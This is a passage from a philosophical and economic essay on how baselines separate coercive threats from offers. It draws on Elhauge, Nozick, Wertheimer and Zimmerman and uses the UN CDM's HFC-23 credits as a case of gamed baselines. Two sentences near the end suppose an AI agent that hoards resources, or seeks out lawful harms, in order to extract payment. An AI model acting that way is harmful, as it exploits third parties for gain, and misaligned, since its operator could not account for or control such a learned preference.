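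However, the fix gives A a reason to keep harm predictable, because A loses the right to charge B if it closes its plant. The same incentive existed under the CDM. A plant with a historical output of 10,000 tons and a waste rate of 3 percent could claim 300 tons of HFC-23, or about 3.5 million credits a year. Improving its rate to 1.4 percent would have cut its credits to about 1.6 million. The methodologies panel warned that plants had a strong incentive to stay open beyond their normal lifetime, or to avoid improving their waste rate when they refurbished. It also noted that the waste-rate limit did not account for technical progress.

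### A new use for the parts

Suppose that after D, A opens a plant that uses the parts. The parts are now worth 20 a month to A after all costs. A offers to leave them on the market if B pays 25.

| What happens | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pays 25 and A leaves the parts alone | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| The rule forbids A's proposal, so A uses the parts | 20 | 35 | 55 |

B's frozen baseline is 100, because on D nobody expected A to need the parts. Refusing the proposal leaves B 65 below that, so it counts as a threat under the rule. If the rule forbids the deal, A loses 5 a month and B loses 40. Using the better of B's two baselines doesn't help, because the frozen one is still 100.

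A similar dispute has arisen over the conditions that governments attach to benefits. Kreimer's *Allocational Sanctions* (1984) uses history as a baseline, alongside equal treatment and prediction. If a government has been paying a benefit unconditionally, taking it away from people who refuse a new condition makes them worse off than before. According to Elhauge, Kreimer defended this baseline by arguing that people rely on benefits they already receive.

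Elhauge argues that a historical baseline is wrong whenever it differs from a good prediction of what the government would otherwise do. If the government would otherwise end a benefit, forbidding the condition prevents people from keeping the benefit by agreeing, so their reliance on it is a reason to allow the deal. A historical baseline can also allow a condition on a new benefit that the government would otherwise have given to everyone. Nobody has relied on that benefit yet, but the condition still penalizes those who refuse. Elhauge would keep history as evidence, since a government that has long paid a benefit will probably continue, but he would set it aside when better evidence points the other way.

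A rule-maker could add an exception for changed circumstances. Elhauge reviews several versions that scholars have proposed for contract law, where one party demands new terms after something has changed. Alan Schwartz would enforce the new terms after any change, which is too generous in the parts example. If A found a use for the parts worth 3 a month, it would still lose 2 a month by buying them at a cost of 5, and it would leave B alone if it couldn't demand money. Richard Posner would require that the change make it impossible to perform the old contract. That is too strict, since A can always choose not to buy the parts, even when it has a plant that needs them.

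In his version, Jason Johnston asks whether the change has made the old arrangement unprofitable. Elhauge objects that a supplier may break a profitable contract because someone else offers a higher price. A is in a similar position, because leaving B alone still costs it nothing, but using the parts now earns it 20.

A better exception would apply if A now prefers buying the parts to leaving B alone without payment. But A's bond also meets that condition. To exclude the bond, the rule-maker has to go back to Elhauge's question of what A would have done in a world without threats.

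A frozen baseline can still determine who bears the burden of proof. The rule-maker could presume that A would have kept behaving in line with the forecast made on D, and let A show that something real has changed. A company with a new plant could easily do so. Most agents that have changed nothing since D would never need to be investigated.

Without an exception, the value of the freeze depends on how many changes are real. Consider all the agents that would start buying parts after D if they could charge workshops to stop. Let *g* be the share with a real use worth 20 a month, and suppose that the others would rely on unconditional bonds, which the freeze would deter. Each honest deal that the rule forbids costs a workshop 40 a month, while each bond it deters saves a workshop 33. Workshops gain on average if

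$$33(1-g) > 40g$$

which means that *g* must be below about 45 percent. If the rule-maker cares about the combined income of both sides, the limit is only about 12 percent, because a forbidden deal costs them 45 together and a deterred bond saves them only 6. Shortly after D, few agents will have had time to build plants. Their share is likely to grow later, so a fixed date becomes harder to defend as it gets older.

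### Keeping to the date

The rule-maker also has to enforce the frozen baseline when doing so hurts B. Suppose A puts up an unconditional bond after D. B is then 32 a month better off if the rule-maker makes an exception and lets B pay. A rule-maker who wants to help B will be tempted to make the exception, and if A expects this, the frozen baseline won't deter A.

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) models the same problem as a game. A developer decides whether to build a polluting plant that is worth building only if it can sell credits. The CDM's board would prefer that nobody built the plant, but once it is running, the board has to choose between letting it pollute and issuing credits so that the developer will clean up most of the pollution. The board issues the credits, and the developer builds the plant because it foresees this. This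 happens even if the board knows exactly what emissions would have been without the scheme, so a more accurate baseline doesn't solve the problem.

Calel thinks repeating the game doesn't help either. Developers do best by always building, and the board then does best by always paying. He concludes that the board needs some way to commit itself to withholding credits. Otherwise, it may be better to pay for the clean-up directly from an international fund.

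A rule-maker with many cases may have a better chance than Calel's board. If he refuses an exception for B, A has to buy the parts or forfeit its bond, and other agents may notice before they put up bonds of their own. But B loses out so that they can learn this.

The UN eventually relied less on each plant's history. CDM Watch (2011), a campaign group's briefing, reports that the board suspended the HFC-23 method in 2010 after an investigation confirmed major loopholes. The briefing says the proposed revision would base the output limit on a plant's average historical production instead of its maximum, and would cut the highest permitted waste rate from 3 percent to either 1 or 1.4 percent. EIA's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011), a statement by an environmental group, reports that the board adopted changes in November 2011 that reduced credits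 by two thirds. The group thought plants still had an incentive to overproduce.

The panel's 2010 note gives 1.4 percent as the best practice reported in 2005 and mentions one plant that averaged 1.1 percent over five months. A limit of 1 percent is therefore a standard for how little waste gas a well-run plant should produce, whatever its own record, rather than a description of what most plants had been doing.

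## Would a moral baseline close the gap?

A moral baseline stops an agent from gaming the test if the threatened harm would wrong the recipient. The baseline depends on how the agent ought to treat the recipient, and announcing a wrong in advance doesn't make it permissible. But a moral baseline doesn't prevent gaming if the agent has a right to cause the harm, and agent A may have a right to buy parts on the open market.

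Suppose for now that A has a duty to leave workshop B alone. B's baseline is then 100 in January, March and April. A's bond, purchasing policy or ten months of purchases may change what A will do, but not its duty to B. Refusing to pay leaves B with 35, below that baseline, so the demand is a threat. Like the proposed 1 percent limit on waste gas, this baseline comes from a standard of conduct and doesn't depend on A's record. A demand therefore also counts as a threat when the person making it was doing the harm long before any date at which a rule-maker might freeze the baseline.

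A could still shift the baseline if its duty depended on its costs. Suppose A must leave the parts alone unless doing so would cost it more than 10 a month. The March contract's penalty of 50 would then release A from its duty to B. To prevent this, the rule-maker has to ignore costs that A brought on itself.

### The baseline the recipient prefers

Nozick proposed that when the predicted course of events differs from the morally required one, the baseline should be whichever the recipient prefers. He therefore counted both the slave owner and the addict's supplier as making threats. The slave prefers the moral baseline, on which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the predictive one, on which he gets his usual dose.

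In effect, the rule gives the recipient the better of the two baselines. For B, the result depends on whether A owes it anything:

| A's situation | Forecast for B | What A owes B | Nozick's baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bond, and a duty to leave B alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | Threat |
| No bond and no duty | 100 | 35 | 100 | Threat |
| Unconditional bond, and a duty to leave B alone | 35 | 100 | 100 | Threat |
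| Unconditional bond and no duty | 35 | 35 | 35 | Offer |

A's advance commitment works only in the last row, where A was free to buy the parts all along.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Gorr objected that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines differ, they should also matter when the baselines agree. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them. Nozick's rule avoids this result by letting the recipient choose only between what would happen and what ought to happen.

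Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, denies that the rightness of the threatened act matters. He compares a blackmailer who threatens to tell the press about an affair with one who threatens to tell the police about an attempt to pervert the course of justice. Perhaps the first ought to keep quiet and the second ought to speak, but we call both demands threats.

Nozick's rule gives the same answer in both cases as long as neither blackmailer would say anything if he couldn't ask for money. But each could first leave a letter with a lawyer, who would send it unless the blackmailer withdrew it. The moral baseline would still protect the victim blackmailed over the affair. Neither baseline would protect the other victim, because his blackmailer would now report him and ought to, so the demand for money would count as an offer. After an advance commitment, Nozick's rule therefore treats the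 two cases differently because of a moral difference that Stevens thinks is irrelevant.

### Wertheimer's two conditions

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer bases his account of coercion on rights in *Coercion* (1987). On this account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a proposal coerces only if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be and he has no reasonable choice but to give in. The first condition usually means that the proposer would violate the recipient's rights.

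Both conditions involve moral judgments. As Kiener describes it, the second is met only if the victim is morally entitled to give in. Someone who would otherwise lose an arm may be entitled to damage a car, but nobody is entitled to kill a person to keep their own flowers from being trampled. B probably meets this condition, since paying 30 hurts only B and refusing would leave it 35 worse off. If A instead demanded that B poison a river, the same loss might not entitle B to obey.

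Besides the statistical and moral baselines, Wertheimer considers a "phenomenological" one, which depends on how the recipient sees the proposal, according to *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a university handout on his work. A could manipulate this baseline too, though it would take time. B is used to having the parts, so it will probably see a demand in April as a threat. After ten months without them, B might be relieved to receive the same demand.

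### The employer on the island

Zimmerman wanted to explain why some offers are coercive without having to settle first who has which rights. He describes a factory owner who kidnaps a man, takes him to an island and abandons him on the beach. The next day, the owner offers him a job that is much worse than any on the mainland. The man would starve without the job, so the proposal makes him better off, and Zimmerman accepts that it is an offer. But he says it is coercive because the owner is the reason the man can't work on the mainland.

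The only other factory on the island has equally bad jobs. Its owner had nothing to do with the kidnapping, but he reaches the beach first and makes the same offer. Zimmerman says this owner exploits the man's misfortune without coercing him. The two proposals have the same terms, and the man will starve if he refuses either one. They differ only in whether the proposer had a part in putting him on the island.

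On Zimmerman's account, an offer therefore coerces if the recipient would strongly prefer some feasible situation to the one he was in before the proposal, and the proposer is actively preventing him from having it. The slave owner meets both conditions even if someone else originally enslaved the man, as long as the owner now stops him from freeing himself.

The account also covers costs that A creates for itself. A proposer's costs can make the better situation unfeasible if he merely fails to help, but not if he actively prevents it. Freeing a slave is feasible however much the owner would lose. Likewise, A can't argue that forfeiting its bond would make leaving B alone too expensive.

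B would have its 100 if A stopped buying up the parts, so A's proposal is coercive even when it counts as an offer under the predicted-behavior test. Zimmerman gives a very similar example, in which a man quietly corners the market in penicillin and then charges an infected customer an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to say that the monopolist coerces the customer. He thinks the same price would be exploitative but not coercive if an accident had destroyed everyone else's penicillin.

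A company whose plant uses the parts also prevents B from having them, so Zimmerman's two conditions would make its proposal to leave them on the market for 30 coercive too. He sees a similar difficulty with prosecutors. One charges a suspect with trafficking because he has a strong case, and only later thinks of a plea bargain. Another has a weak case and brings the same charge to frighten the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thinks that only the second coerces, and concludes that the proposer's intention matters in at least some cases. The plant resembles the first prosecutor and A's bond resembles the second, but investigators again need evidence of purpose to tell them apart.

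The account also doesn't entirely escape questions about rights. An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's article suggested two cases to him. In one, a thief takes a man's car and offers to return it if the man does a disagreeable task. In the other, the man had stolen the car years before, and its rightful owner takes it back and makes the same offer. In both cases, the proposer removes the man from a situation he prefers. Zimmerman wasn't sure whether the rightful owner coerces the man, and said that we might have to reject some intuitions in favor of the theory. Similarly, if the supplier had promised its whole stock to A and had been selling it to B by mistake, most people would want to know this before judging A.

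The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute over coercive offers may be mostly verbal. If anything coerces the man on the island, it is the kidnapping, or whatever the employer does to keep him there. The employer's offer merely takes advantage of it. This suggests that a rule-maker could prohibit the bond in March instead of reclassifying the letter in April, but he would still have to distinguish that bond from an ordinary guarantee that A will buy parts it needs.

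### When forbidding the proposal makes things worse

Elhauge argues that a moral baseline hurts the people it is meant to protect. It gives a different result from a good forecast only when the proposer would do the harm anyway. Blocking his proposal in those cases leaves both sides worse off, as it does when A has a plant that uses the parts. It also leads to more of the immoral conduct than allowing the deal would. For example, the slave is beaten when the deal would have spared him.

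Elhauge's remedy is a stronger penalty for the harm itself. Suppose the law forbids buying up parts to leave them unused, but enforcement is so rare that offenders expect to pay only 10 a month in fines. A competes with B and gains 15 a month when B runs short, after paying for the parts but before any fine. A would then buy the parts even if it could never charge B for stopping.

| What the rule-maker does | What happens | A gets | B gets |
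|---|---|---|---|
| Allows the deal | B pays 30 and A leaves the parts alone | 30 | 70 |
| Forbids the deal | A buys the parts and risks a fine | 5 | 35 |
| Raises the expected fine to 20 | A leaves B alone | 0 | 100 |

Raising the fine is clearly best for B, but Elhauge adds that there are often good reasons not to. Courts apply the law imprecisely, and a heavy fine might deter companies from keeping sensible reserves of parts. Even the best penalties will therefore leave some harm undeterred, and allowing deals can reduce that harm.

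He also finds the moral baseline vague, because Nozick never defined what morality requires. If breaking a contract is always wrong, as some people think, every threat to break one would be impermissible. A customer then could not make a binding promise to pay more, even to a supplier who would otherwise stop delivering.

This objection is strong if the number of people who would do the harm anyway is fixed. But if a rule-maker tolerates such cases, agents can create more of them. If ten workshops each deal with a competitor like the one in the table, allowing their deals saves each workshop 35 a month, or 350 in total. If this encourages eleven other agents to put up unconditional bonds, those agents' targets lose 33 each, or 363 in total, which exceeds the gain.

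Elhauge would allow the ten deals and void the other eleven, because nobody would put up such a bond in a world without threats. That is the best result if investigators can tell the two groups apart. A moral baseline forbids all twenty-one, which is worse for the first ten workshops but requires no evidence of what each agent would otherwise have done. The harder that evidence is to find, the more attractive a moral baseline becomes.

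Payments can also prolong harm that began for other reasons. A slave owner who has lost interest in the beatings may continue them because he can now sell exemptions. His threats have become contrived by Elhauge's test, but an outsider sees the same daily beatings as before.

### Harm that the law allows

A threat is easy to condemn when the law forbids the threatened act and enforces the ban, which is why Elhauge sets such cases aside. If the ban isn't enforced, the proposal still counts as a threat under a moral baseline, but forbidding the proposal may leave the victim to suffer the harm. Lawful acts are the hardest case, because the rule-maker first has to find something wrong with the act.

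Some philosophers judge whether a threat is wrong by whether carrying it out would be wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mitchell Berman takes this view of coercive threats. This test gives no reason to object to A if anyone may buy the parts.

Grant Lamond instead thinks the distinctive wrong is proposing to do something because the other person doesn't want it. This fits A well, who would have no interest in the parts if B didn't need them. But the encyclopedia's objection is that people may sometimes set out to put others at a disadvantage. For example, someone who arranges for a social rival to sit between two bores at dinner isn't being nice, but hardly needs a moral justification for doing it.

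It is therefore unclear whether B has any claim against A. B has no contract with the supplier. If another manufacturer needed the whole stock and outbid B for it, B would still drop to 35, and few people would say the manufacturer had wronged B. So B can't have a general right to the parts. At most, it has a claim against buyers who leave them unused.

One possible basis is John Locke's view that people may take land and other natural resources for themselves if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A fails this condition by leaving B nothing, but Locke was writing about natural resources, whereas the supplier made these parts and chose to sell them to A. A manufacturer that used every part would also leave B nothing, so this principle alone doesn't distinguish A from that manufacturer.

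To give B a claim, a rule-maker has to settle several questions:

- What counts as using the parts? A company that keeps a reserve against shortages has a use for parts that sit on a shelf, and so does a trader waiting for a better price.
- How much may B claim? If B is entitled only to enough income to survive, and it can survive on 35, its moral baseline is 35 and A's demand is an offer. If B is entitled to half its usual parts, and its income falls evenly with its supply, the baseline is 67.5 and the demand is a threat.
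- Who has the claim? B may have bought the part for ten years, while another workshop may only be planning to open.
- Why does the claim bind A but not the supplier? The supplier could stop making the part tomorrow, and B would lose just as much.

A natural answer to the last question appeals to purpose, since it says that the supplier would not be stopping production to get money from B. The duty that best fits this case is a duty not to harm others, at a cost to oneself, in order to be paid for stopping. To find out whether A has broken it, investigators must ask why A bought the parts, or what A would have done in a world without threats.

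The rule-maker could avoid those questions by specifically banning buying the whole stock of a part that has only one supplier and leaving it unused. Neither a bond nor a record of purchases would then lower B's baseline. But A could look for another lawful harm, such as hiring the only mechanic who can repair B's machines and giving him no work. A software agent that can search many markets might find such opportunities faster than the rule-maker can ban them.

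### Combining prediction with a moral floor

A rule-maker can use a forecast to catch lawful harms and add a moral floor to keep the baseline from falling below what the recipient has a right to. The next table compares five rules, assuming that B has no claim to the parts and that the slave owner beats his slave with no thought of gain.

| Baseline | Demand without a bond | Demand with an unconditional bond | Company whose plant uses the parts | Slave owner |
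|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted behavior | Threat | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| The recipient's rights | Offer | Offer | Offer | Threat |
| The better of these two (Nozick) | Threat | Offer | Offer | Threat |
| No-threat baseline | Threat | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| The better of the no-threat baseline and the recipient's rights | Threat | Threat | Offer | Threat |

The last rule gives the most plausible results. Zimmerman quotes a similar proposal by the philosopher Daniel Lyons. On Lyons's account, an offer coerces a reluctant recipient if he knows either that he has a right to the benefit on easier terms or that the proposer would have given it to him on easier terms had there been no chance to trade.

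Lyons's wording needs two changes. The rule-maker should drop the requirement that B know what A would otherwise have done, because B may not know this, especially if A hides its plans. He should also suppose that the chance to trade was already missing in March, before A put up its bond.

Elhauge's objection in the slave owner's case applies even to the best of these rules, because forbidding the proposal may mean that the slave is beaten. A moral floor adds little if the law already prevents the beating. It is most useful when the harm violates someone's rights but investigators can't determine what the agent would have done without the prospect of payment. For example, an AI agent may have learned a preference for hoarding in training, and its operator may deny having wanted it. If hoarding violates B's rights, investigators don't need to know where the preference came from.

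Taking the better of two baselines doesn't help with justified threats. A police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is still making a threat if nobody would otherwise have shot the gunman. The rule could instead require that refusal leave the recipient below both baselines. That would clear the officer, because the gunman has no right to keep threatening people. But it would also clear the slave owner, whose slave expects a beating anyway, and A, even without a bond, if B has no claim to the parts. An explicit exception for the police would wrongly clear fewer people.
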